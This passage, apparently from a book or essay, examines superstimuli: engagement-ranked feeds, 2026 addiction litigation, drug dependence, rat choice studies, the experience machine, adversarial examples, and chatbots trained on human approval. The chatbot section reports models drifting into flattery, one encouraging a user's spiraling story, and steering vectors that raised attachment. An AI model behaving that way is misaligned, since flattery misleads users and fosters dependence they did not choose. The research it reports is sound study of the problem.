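A large share of adults use pornography regularly, and some search for an image that they haven't yet found. In *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use*, people with problematic use described switching between items to keep their arousal up. One 26-year-old man said that he looked for the "best" one, sometimes for hours, and was "never satisfied". He was searching for something better than anything on the screen, whereas a gull that retrieves the larger of two eggs is only choosing between the eggs in front of it. We can't tell from self-reports by people with problematic use how common this searching is among other users.

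Choosing from an enormous collection differs from building a superstimulus, but image generators narrow the gap because a user can describe a scene and keep adjusting it until it suits him. On ordinary sites, much of the selection happens before the user starts looking. Kampa and colleagues suggest that AI-driven recommendations and an endless supply of new material may together make online pornography more addictive than offline sex.

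## Feeds and chatbots that learn what holds attention

The man who spent hours looking for the "best" pornographic video had to search for it himself, but on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, software does most of the searching. A recommender system, a program that picks items for each user from a huge collection, chooses what comes next based on which videos the user watches or scrolls past.

### How a feed searches

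Each time a feed shows a user an item, it records the response, such as a click, a like or the number of seconds watched. It then updates its predictions of how this user will respond to other items, and puts first the items it predicts will get the strongest response. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends.

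A much simplified feed could learn by the kind of error correction that researchers use to model dopamine. Suppose it predicts viewing time for each topic and corrects the prediction by a fifth of the error after every video:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.2 × (seconds watched − old prediction)

The feed starts by predicting that a new user will watch a video on any topic for 10 seconds. The user watches a cooking video for 12 seconds, a football clip for 8 and a quarrel between strangers for 25, so the predictions become 10.4, 9.6 and 13. If the feed then shows only the topic with the highest prediction, it shows quarrels. After the user watches five more quarrels for 25 seconds each, the prediction for quarrels is about 21, while the one for cooking is still 10.4 because the feed has not shown another cooking video. The user may well have enjoyed the cooking video most, but the calculation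 does not include enjoyment.

Real systems also learn from the behaviour of millions of other users, and they occasionally try unfamiliar items. As with the crisp manufacturer, nobody at the company has to know why a quarrel holds this person's attention. But a feed can run a separate search for each user, while a manufacturer has to choose one recipe for all its customers.

A feed that only chooses among existing videos can still show people much stronger stimuli than they would usually come across, because it has so many to choose from. Suppose the length of time that different videos hold one person's attention follows a bell curve. The strongest of ten random videos will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, and the strongest of a million about 4.9. Someone who hears ten pieces of gossip in a day gets the strongest of ten, while a feed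 with accurate predictions can show them something close to the strongest of a million. The people who make videos can also see which ones do well and make more like them, so the collection shifts towards whatever the ranking favours.

Suppose viewing time correlates only 0.3 with how glad the person is, the next day, to have watched. If both follow bell curves, the video with the longest viewing time out of a million is on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean for viewing time, but only 0.3 × 4.9, or about 1.5, above the mean for gladness. The person would do about as well with the best of ten videos chosen for gladness. The 0.3 is invented, but any correlation well below 1 leaves a gap between how far the video is above the mean on the two measures, and the gap widens as the collection grows.

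TikTok users who press "not interested" under a video about weight loss may still be shown others on the subject, according to Loupia (2026) in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*. One possible reason is that users rarely press the button, whereas the feed collects data from every second they watch.

### Scrolling, autoplay and unpredictable rewards

Other design features keep people on a feed for longer or help bring them back. Endless scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader would otherwise have to decide whether to go on. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. Push notifications reach people who have put the phone away, and they resemble the cues that trigger wanting in a smoker.

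In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), regulators say that constantly "rewarding" users with new content shifts the brain into "autopilot mode", and that research shows this may lead to compulsive behaviour. They also fault TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. This evidence concerns TikTok's features in combination. Measuring what autoplay adds would require switching it off for a random half of users and changing nothing else. The companies are well placed to run such tests, since they control the software and already measure the results.

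The usual explanation for why feeds hold attention is variable reward, meaning rewards that come unpredictably. The idea goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained rats to press a lever for food. Morgan and Ackerman argue in *Co-Creative Vulnerability* that social media platforms copied his method by delivering highly rewarding content only intermittently. They argue by analogy and report no experiment on feeds.

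The analogy does explain well why people keep scrolling through dull material. If one video in five is good, a run of eight dull ones will happen about 17 per cent of the time (0.8⁸), so the user can infer very little from it about whether the feed has got worse. If every video had been good until then, a single dull one would be a clear sign. But unpredictability alone doesn't make a learned value grow without limit, as we saw with the slot machine. A feed also doesn't need to be deliberately unpredictable to keep people scrolling, because any ranking system that makes mistakes will mix good videos with bad ones.

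### What people would choose for themselves

People could spend long hours on a feed because they enjoy it, because they cannot stop, or because all their friends are there. Economists have tried to separate these explanations. In a 2020 study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook and compared them with people who kept it. In 2022, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song attributed a substantial share of social media use to self-control problems, meaning that people used it more than they would have chosen to in advance.

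Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found another reason to distrust viewing time, because some people would pay to eliminate a platform they use. For example, a hypothetical student might want £40 to quit a platform while everyone else stayed, but pay £10 to have everyone quit together. The student's use isn't evidence of liking the platform or of a superstimulus, because the student stays for the other people there. The same thing could happen with an unpleasant party that nobody dares to miss.

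Smita Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the feed's ranking with what users say they want. Morgan and Ackerman cite their work as evidence that platforms amplify emotionally arousing and polarising content. Stated preferences are not always wiser than the ones people act on, since people may claim to want more serious news than they would read. Still, if the feed's ranking differs from one based on stated preferences, a feed trained on users' answers would optimise for something different.

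Critics of the addiction comparison point out that social media has small average effects on wellbeing. This is a good objection to the claim that feeds harm most people, but the average effect can be small even if a few people are seriously harmed. If a platform lowered the wellbeing of 5 per cent of users by half a standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by 0.025 standard deviations. A trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop.

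The word "addiction" is also in dispute. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that half of Americans call themselves addicted to their phones. A label that fits half the population can hardly identify people who have lost control, and self-diagnosis of addiction is also unreliable for pornography. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the more common problem is displacement, in which a mildly excessive habit takes time from sleep, exercise or friends. A feed can do this even if nobody craves it, by being slightly more appealing than the alternatives at any given moment.

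### Courts and regulators in 2026

Several courts and regulators have nevertheless taken up the idea of addictive design. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The verdict was for $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026).

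Other cases ended without a verdict against Meta. In the second Los Angeles trial, Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap, the company behind Snapchat, as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). In August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to a much larger settlement with 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the amount at $17 billion, about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction suit with states* (NBC News, 2026) puts it at up to $16 billion.

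Under the proposed settlement, children on Instagram and Facebook will get a hard cap on daily use, enforced pauses, no push notifications during school hours and limits on features such as "like" counts. Apart from new controls on harmful content, these measures mostly limit how long and how often a child uses the feed. They leave largely unchanged how the feed learns what holds that child's attention.

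The European Commission wants to go further, using the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In July it followed its February finding against TikTok with a similar one against Meta, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). In its view, Meta should turn off autoplay and endless scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make the recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Only the last change would affect what the ranking selects for. The Commission also found that people easily dismiss Meta's existing time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers. In November it issued another finding against TikTok, over feeds that keep showing people videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

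All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can reply before the Commission decides. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). *Press-Release Governance* (2026), on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and the decision largely strategic and symbolic.

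These legal actions don't settle the scientific question. The Los Angeles jury judged what had happened to one person, and a settlement ends a case before a jury can decide it. The Commission is asking whether companies took a risk seriously enough, and a company can fail that test even if most of its users come to no harm.

### Chatbots that learn to please

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user rather than choosing from a collection. Its developers train it partly on human approval. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this training works well when people can judge an answer at once, as with working code, but badly for advice about a marriage or a career. With such advice, what someone wants to hear may differ from what would help, and the people rating answers see only the conversation.

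Raters may be only slightly biased towards flattery in any single comparison. Suppose they choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100. The usual formula for turning choices into scores then gives flattery an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. But a model can add a compliment to almost any answer, so training can favour flattery nearly everywhere. Developers who train a model heavily to maximise such a score can end up with one that is worse by the standard they cared about.

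In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Anderson and colleagues take the episode as evidence that the problem is more than a rare accident. They add that users complained both when the chatbot affirmed everything they said and when it became cold. The complaints may have come from different people, but they show why a company can't simply remove the warmth.

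Praise normally signals that a person has done something well or that somebody values them, and it is informative because people don't give it to everyone. Morgan and Ackerman compare a chatbot's "that's a brilliant idea!" to the flashing lights and cheerful messages of a video game, and suspect that it is more powerful because many users think the system is cleverer than they are. They think people doing creative work may be especially susceptible, since they have to share unfinished ideas and stay open to suggestions. They don't test these hypotheses in their paper.

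Morgan and Ackerman also claim that a language model aims to keep the user talking whether or not the conversation is useful. That claim is too broad. Training on approval rewards a pleasing answer, which may be short, and a company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message. But the company profits if users renew, so it has a reason to want them to come back.

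Anderson and colleagues cite experiments by Myra Cheng and others in which flattering AI models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for the benefit of others. Earlier work by Cheng's group found that models endorse questionable accounts of a situation far more often than people do. Other researchers found that users readily take personal advice from chatbots but end up no better off.

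The worst cases come from news reports and look more like compulsion. In one, a speculative late-night chat grew into days of continuous conversation. The user slept and ate less and sometimes asked for a sanity check, but the chatbot kept encouraging the story. Such reports don't establish how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. They do show that a chatbot, unlike food, can adapt to a doubt as soon as the user expresses it.

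Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode, trained and judged on later outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal. Users could choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks a problem through with them and one that challenges them. These outcomes are harder to use than approval, which is immediate and plentiful, because they arrive weeks later, for few users, and have many other causes. An optional mode also helps only people who turn it on, and those who most enjoy flattery have the least reason to do so.

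### A month with a friendly chatbot

Kirk and colleagues measured how people respond to such a system over time. In Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, they found a direction in the internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Adding this "steering vector" to the model's processing made it joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to vary how strongly the model showed these behaviors, much as Ross-Smith varied the thickness of a rod for gull chicks.

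The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about British politics. After each conversation they rated how engaging and likeable it was, from 0 to 100. Every week they reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which was the main measure of attachment.

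At first, people found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. But ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap shrank to about 4 points over the next 19 sessions. A company that asked for ratings only after a first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

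Attachment, however, increased. People who talked to the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the difference grew over the month. Their interest in having an AI companion in future also rose by about 6 points, while their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the chatbot more without liking it more.

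The trial's measure of wanting is weak. Researchers told participants when to talk, so the trial could not record whether anyone would have sought out the chatbot unprompted. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and being sad to lose something is different from being driven to get it. The trial's one test of behaviour came at the end, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44 per cent did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to a chatbot only once, but the researchers had not assigned people to those two groups at random. On average, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones.

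Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, but about a quarter of people would have shown this pattern if both measures had drifted at random. Comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For personal talks with a warm version instead of political talks with a cold one, it was one more for every 11 people.

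A month of warm conversation had no detectable effect on emotional health (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, ±0.05). It also did not make people less lonely or more socially connected. Their mood improved just after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, though apparently because only the political conversations had helped.

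Appeal, attachment and the wish for a future companion all peaked at the moderately warm setting, 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a machine claiming a life of its own begins to seem uncanny. If so, exaggeration triggered a competing response, as the largest eggshells did in black-headed gulls. That limit may not protect people much, because typical models are still below the peak and moving towards it. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking had risen each year, reaching 0.28 in the typical 2025 model.

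The trial compared chatbots only with each other, not with a friend, so like the snack auctions, it cannot identify a superstimulus. It does show that a developer can change how attached people become by adjusting a single setting. The major AI companies now give users a version of that control by letting them choose between a warm tone and a businesslike one. Someone who keeps changing the tone until the conversation feels right is tuning a stimulus to their own response, much faster than a cook could by adjusting a potato recipe.

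## What stops most people from being captured

Most people who try an addictive drug never become dependent on it, even though drugs act on dopamine more directly than any food, video or chatbot. Who gets captured must therefore depend partly on something besides the strength of the stimulus.

### How many people who try a drug become dependent

*Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) used interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. The researchers counted people as dependent if they had ever shown at least three of nine signs for a month, or repeatedly over a longer period. The signs included failed attempts to stop and continued use despite known harm. A later national survey, quoted by the reference site Drug Policy Facts, estimated the chance of becoming dependent within ten years of first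 use.

| Drug | Had tried it, 1990–92 | Became dependent, of those who had tried it | Dependent within ten years, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 75.6% | 31.9% | – |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23.1% | – |
| Cocaine | 16.2% | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| Alcohol | 91.5% | 15.4% | 11.0% |
| Cannabis | 46.3% | 9.1% | 5.9% |

These figures include anyone who had used the drug even once, so they understate the risk for people who continue. Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier survey of people who had used a drug more than five times, in which 44 per cent of heroin users and about 20 per cent of cannabis users had developed dependence or a related disorder.

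Surveys also miss people who have died from drug use. The 1990–92 sample included 64 heroin users aged 35 to 44 but only 13 aged 45 to 54, and one of those 13 had ever been dependent. Anthony and colleagues suspect many dependent users had died young. If ten dependent users had died for every 100 heroin users still alive, the true rate would be 33 in 110, or 30 per cent, instead of 23 per cent.

The survey rate can also mislead because people choose whether to try a drug. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 are so vulnerable to cocaine that half would become dependent if they tried it. Suppose 40 of the vulnerable people try it and 20 become dependent, while 122 of the other 900 try it and 7 become dependent. Then 16.2 per cent of the population has tried cocaine and 16.7 per cent of those have become dependent, as in the survey. But if all 1,000 had tried it, about 10 per cent would have become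 dependent. The survey rate would overstate the risk for the whole population because vulnerable people were more likely to try the drug.

The bias is in the opposite direction if vulnerable people avoid cocaine because they suspect they would like it too much. Some evidence supports the first pattern, since people who start using illegal drugs before about 17 are more likely to develop problems, even allowing for how long they have used them. Either way, most people who try these drugs do not become dependent, although for heroin the majority may be smaller than the table suggests.

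### Fullness and tolerance

Fullness limits how much people eat. Even on the ultra-processed diet in Hall and colleagues' trial, people stopped well short of eating everything on offer. But fullness doesn't stop someone from choosing the same food the next day, and variety can partly overcome it. Someone too full to finish their potatoes may still eat cake, much as a new film can revive arousal that a familiar one no longer produces.

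Fullness doesn't limit direct stimulation of the brain, and some rats pressed a lever for it until they were exhausted. Fullness doesn't limit watching a video feed either, so the first bodily limit a viewer reaches is the need for sleep.

Tolerance, the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated use, is a less reliable protection. It makes a fixed dose less rewarding, but the user can take a bigger one. Even at a fixed dose, tolerance may develop too slowly to prevent capture. If the dopamine surge in the earlier worked example of Redish's model shrinks by 1 per cent with each dose, the drug's learned value stops growing at about 5.5, still more than five times the value of the food.

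### Company against drugs

A strong stimulus has to compete with whatever else is available. In most animal experiments on addiction, the only choice is to take the drug or go without, according to *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*. When Lenoir and colleagues offered rats a choice between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, 94 per cent preferred the water. Saccharin is also an artificial stimulus, since it tastes sweet but has no calories.

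In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues tested social contact as a natural alternative to drugs. Nader (2021) describes the method in *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse*. A rat first learned to press a lever that opened a door to another rat for 60 seconds. It then learned to press a different lever for an infusion of heroin or methamphetamine. Finally, the researchers repeatedly let it choose between the two.

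The US National Institute on Drug Abuse reports in *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) that the rats chose company over the drug more than 90 per cent of the time. They did so whatever the dose, even if they normally lived with other rats or had scored high on tests of addiction. The choice also affected later craving. Rats that the researchers simply cut off from methamphetamine pressed for it 15 to 25 times in half an hour on the first day of abstinence, and 32 to 38 times on day 45. Rats that had given it up for company showed no reliable increase.

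According to NIDA (2018), addicted rats were likely to switch from company to the drug only when researchers delayed the company enough or punished the rats for choosing it. Delay matters because most human superstimuli are available immediately, while seeing a friend takes planning. Suppose company is worth nine times as much as a drug but loses a tenth of its remaining value with each second of waiting. After 21 seconds, it is worth slightly less than the drug (9 × 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.98).

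NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2021) summarises later experiments in which rats also chose company over cocaine. The rats differed more in their choices when they had to wait longer or work harder for company.

Alcohol gave the opposite result. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022), 28 of the first 32 rats preferred alcohol to company. In a second experiment, rats that had lived alone for at least two weeks pressed for company more than twice as often as rats living in groups, but when they had to choose, both sets of rats took alcohol about 96 per cent of the time. They kept choosing it even when it took 10 to 16 times as much effort.

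The difference may have come from the method, since Augier and colleagues used a different strain of rat from Venniro's and the visits in their first experiment lasted 15 to 45 seconds. But only about 15 per cent of rats of Augier's strain choose alcohol over saccharin. Taken together, the experiments would rank saccharin above alcohol, alcohol above company, and company above heroin. That ranking would make alcohol harder to resist than heroin, although heroin more often leads to dependence in people. The experiments show that rats can choose a good alternative over a powerful drug, but the ranking is a poor guide to which stimuli capture people.

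The kind of company also matters, because a friend can compete with a drug or introduce someone to it. Nader describes an experiment in which rats took the most cocaine when a neighbour they could see was taking it too, and the least when the neighbour had none. *Friend of the Devil* reports that in rodents, repeated defeats by an aggressive animal often increase alcohol use, and isolation in adolescence often increases later drug use.

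### Avoiding what one expects to enjoy

Someone who always finishes a packet of biscuits may stop buying them, just as some social media users would pay to be rid of a platform. To do this, the person has to predict their own response and act before the stimulus is in front of them.

It is hard to tell how often people avoid something because they fear they would like it, since there are many other reasons for not using it. In the 1990–92 survey, 98.5 per cent of people had never tried heroin. Some may have feared that they would like it, but others may have feared the police or never met anyone who sold it. Availability seems to matter. The odds of having been dependent on illegal or misused drugs were nearly twice as high for people in metropolitan areas as for rural people, but there was no such gap for alcohol and tobacco, which were on sale everywhere.

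In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a thought experiment that removes some of these practical reasons. An "experience machine" can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, and they will seem completely real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel. If he was right, people have a general reason to turn down even a perfect superstimulus.

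Most people do say they would refuse. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that when Dan Weijers put Nozick's version to 79 people, only 16 per cent said they would plug in. But people may refuse because they don't want to give up the life they have, whether or not it is real. To test this, Felipe De Brigard told people to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along, then asked whether they wanted to leave.

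According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent of those who were told nothing about their real lives wanted to leave, compared with 13 per cent of those who were told they were really in a maximum-security prison. Even when the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only 50 per cent chose it.

Two surveys allow a rough estimate of how much the status quo matters. About 84 per cent of Weijers's respondents chose reality when the scenario had them already living in it. About 52 per cent of De Brigard's chose it when the scenario had them living in the machine, excluding the version in which their real life was in prison. If attachment to the current life affects both choices equally, it shifts the result by about 16 points each way, and without it about 68 per cent would choose reality. The estimate is rough because the surveys asked different people different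 questions. People leaving the machine would also lose everyone they knew, which is a better reason to stay than habit.

Weijers also tried to remove the status quo from the question. He asked which life a stranger called Boris should choose, and this time 54.5 per cent of 82 people favoured the machine. Removing the status quo accounted for only about 12 points of the increase. Another 12 came from asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and the rest from removing distractions such as doubts about whether the machine would work. Attachment to the status quo therefore explains some of the refusals, but probably less than half.

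*The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the "expertise objection", some philosophers' view that untrained people's answers should count for less than experts'. The objection may be fair if the question is what makes a life good, but not if we want to predict what people will do. A bigger problem for prediction is that people give up nothing when they refuse an imaginary machine.

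Real superstimuli also tend to enter a life gradually. A person can come to spend four hours every evening on a video feed without ever deciding to. Once the habit has formed, attachment to the status quo makes them more likely to keep it, as it did for the people who chose to stay in De Brigard's machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users already find meaning in simulated experiences.

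### Turning down the appetite

People can also change the drive itself. GLP-1 drugs, such as Wegovy and Zepbound, reduce appetite by imitating a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026), a survey of 5,065 US adults, found that 11 per cent were taking one to lose weight, up from 3 per cent in 2024, and that 15 per cent had taken one at some point. About three-quarters of those on brand-name versions called them effective or extremely effective.

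The US adult obesity rate fell from a record 39.9 per cent in 2022 to 36.8 per cent in 2026, according to Gallup. Use of the drugs spread over the same period, which is consistent with their having caused the fall but doesn't prove it. To account for the whole 3.1-point fall, about 28 per cent of the people now taking them must have dropped below the threshold for obesity, a body mass index of 30. A person who starts at 34 would reach that threshold by losing 12 per cent of their weight.

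Gallup's obesity rates rely on what people say they weigh, so they are probably too low. A federal health survey put obesity at around 40 per cent in 2024, as CBS News reported, and found that it had stopped rising for the first time in over a decade.

People taking GLP-1 drugs may lose weight because they crave food less or just because they feel full sooner. Alcohol is a better test of whether the drugs reduce craving, since drinkers seldom stop because they are full. Semafor's *GLP-1 use reaches new high in US* (2026) mentions a small trial in which the drugs helped treat alcohol abuse. If larger trials confirm this, the drugs probably reduce craving more generally, and might weaken other drives that their users would prefer to keep.

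Someone who pays for an appetite drug wants to eat but also wants to want food less. The second want may come from another drive, such as the wish to look attractive, rather than from reason. The person is favouring some of their aims over others, and would have no motive to do so if eating were their only aim. The same is true of people who avoid biscuits or refuse the experience machine.

### How often the brakes fail

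The things that protect most people from capture still fail for many others. In the 1990–92 survey, 24 per cent of Americans aged 15 to 54 had been dependent on tobacco at some point. In 2024, 48.4 million Americans aged 12 or older (16.8 per cent) had had a substance use disorder in the past year, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Substance Use Disorders, Addiction, and Dependence*. More than a third of adults are obese even after the recent fall, though superstimuli are not the cause in every case.

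Low capture rates for individual stimuli can also add up. If ten different superstimuli each independently captured 5 per cent of people, 40 per cent would be captured by at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The true figure would be lower, because the same people often have several problems. But counts of disorders leave out people who lose an hour of sleep every night to a feed and don't meet any definition of addiction.

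Some of the limits on capture are accidents of biology. People feel full because their gut can hold only so much, and that limit would not protect an animal or a machine that took its reward in some other form. Longer exposure to a stimulus can also weaken the preference for alternatives to it. *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013) found that rats with longer daily access to heroin chose it over sweetened water more often than rats with shorter access did.

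Foresight protects people best when they know what they are facing. Nozick describes the experience machine in full before asking people to choose, and heroin is widely known to be dangerous. Crisps and chatbots come with no such warning, and a single use seems harmless because it usually is. Weak superstimuli are also easy to refuse, so the fact that many people can resist pornography or a milkshake is little evidence of how they would respond to something much stronger.

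### Building for customers and building for oneself

Nearly all the human superstimuli described so far were built for customers, with a few exceptions such as home-cooked potatoes and suburban lawns. Nobody has counted the cases, but superstimuli that take skill or money to make are clearly built for customers far more often than not.

Cost is much of the reason people don't develop supernormal stimuli for themselves. If testing recipes for a snack costs £200,000, a company with a million customers spends 20p per customer. A person who wanted the snack only for themselves would have to pay the full £200,000, so they would do better to buy a packet.

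Fullness and boredom limit how much people consume, and they also make it harder for people to tune a stimulus to themselves. A cook who tastes 30 versions of a sauce in an afternoon will be sick of it long before the end, while a company can bring in fresh tasters.

The rarity of home-made superstimuli is weak evidence that people don't want them. When making one becomes easy and each attempt takes seconds, as with image generators, people who would once have bought or searched for a stimulus can make it themselves.

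## Inputs that drive artificial networks past their normal range

A cook tuning a sauce has to guess which ingredient to change next. With a neural network there is no need to guess, because a computer can work out how every part of an input should change to strengthen a given response, then make all the changes at once. The calculation is almost the same as the one used in training. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. To optimise an input, researchers hold the weights fixed and adjust the input:

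new image = old image + η × (gradient of the response)

Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, each chosen to increase a target number. *Characterization of deep neural network features by decodability from human brain activity* describes the usual method, which starts from a random image and repeats these steps until the image strongly activates one chosen unit, a small calculation inside the network that outputs a single number. The target can be any number that a network computes, including a measure of how much a language model prefers one input to another.

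Some arithmetic shows why this works so well. A colour image 256 pixels wide and 256 high consists of 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Let those values run from 0 to 1, and take a very simple unit that multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, and we move every value by 0.01 in whichever direction its weight favours, the response rises by

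196,608 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 20

A change of 0.01 in a pixel is hard to see. Random changes of that size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the response by only about 0.04 (0.01 × 0.01 × √196,608, if all the weights are the same size). A network can therefore process millions of noisy photographs without trouble, even though each has a nearly identical version that would produce a far higher response. Gull chicks also add up features, but only four matter on a striped rod, compared with nearly 200,000 in the image. Real networks have many layers with nonlinear functions between them, so the sum only roughly approximates the response, and researchers have to recalculate the gradient after each step.

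### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually imperceptibly, to make a network get it wrong. It is not always a superstimulus. A network will label a dog as a cat once the "cat" score exceeds the "dog" score, even though the "cat" score may still be lower than it would be for a real cat. But adversarial examples and superstimuli exploit much the same weakness, and researchers have learned a good deal from adversarial examples about which cues networks use.

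Many researchers used to treat adversarial examples as aberrations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested a different idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the image very slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the altered images looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats or ships. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3 per cent correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training.

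In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so every dog might be labelled a cat. A network that relied on visibly doglike features would then learn the wrong label and do worse than chance. The new network still got 43.7 per cent right. It could only have learned this from the tiny alterations, so these must contain patterns that help to identify cats.

Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. They predict the right label, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. They are cues in the full sense because they are reliable within the shaping range. Training favours any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is an ear or a faint texture, so a superstimulus for a network need not look like an exaggerated version of anything. Non-robust features also help explain why an image that fools one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar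 data tend to pick up similar cues.

The patterns are not wholly alien to people, however. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer had given each adversarial image, and did well above chance on most of the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are closely linked to patterns people do recognise. Some adversarial examples do not use predictive features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights.

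Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for that possibility, so their finding still explains many adversarial examples, but not all. Biologists are similarly unsure whether the gull chick's striped rod exploits a real cue. Researchers can at least test this in networks, because an image that exploits a real cue should tend to fool other networks trained on similar data, whereas one that exploits a blind spot should not.

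### Images that drive single brain cells

Nobody can calculate a gradient for a living neuron, so Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used an artificial network that models the visual system. With it they designed images for chosen sites in V4, an intermediate area of the monkey visual cortex. The images pushed activity at those sites beyond naturally occurring levels, as estimated from a sample of ordinary images, because no one can show a monkey every possible scene. Still, this is the same kind of result as the giant egg, obtained for a few cells and by calculation instead of a biologist's hunch.

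Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used a genetic algorithm to create images that strongly activated neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that helps monkeys recognise objects. The algorithm kept the images that made a neuron fire most, recombined and varied them, and repeated the process, all without a model of the cell. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, then evaluated this method on artificial units because the same tests would take far too long with living cells.

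The cues that excite these cells can be as hard to name as those that excite an artificial network. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a single neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to human language. They used a language model to predict which sentences would most strongly activate the brain's language network, then confirmed the predictions by scanning new participants.

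The experiments make it hard to argue that only artificial networks have inputs of this kind. They don't show that a monkey likes the images or would look for more of them, because a cell's firing is one early step in a response and an animal's behaviour depends on a great many cells.

### Why the best-scoring option disappoints

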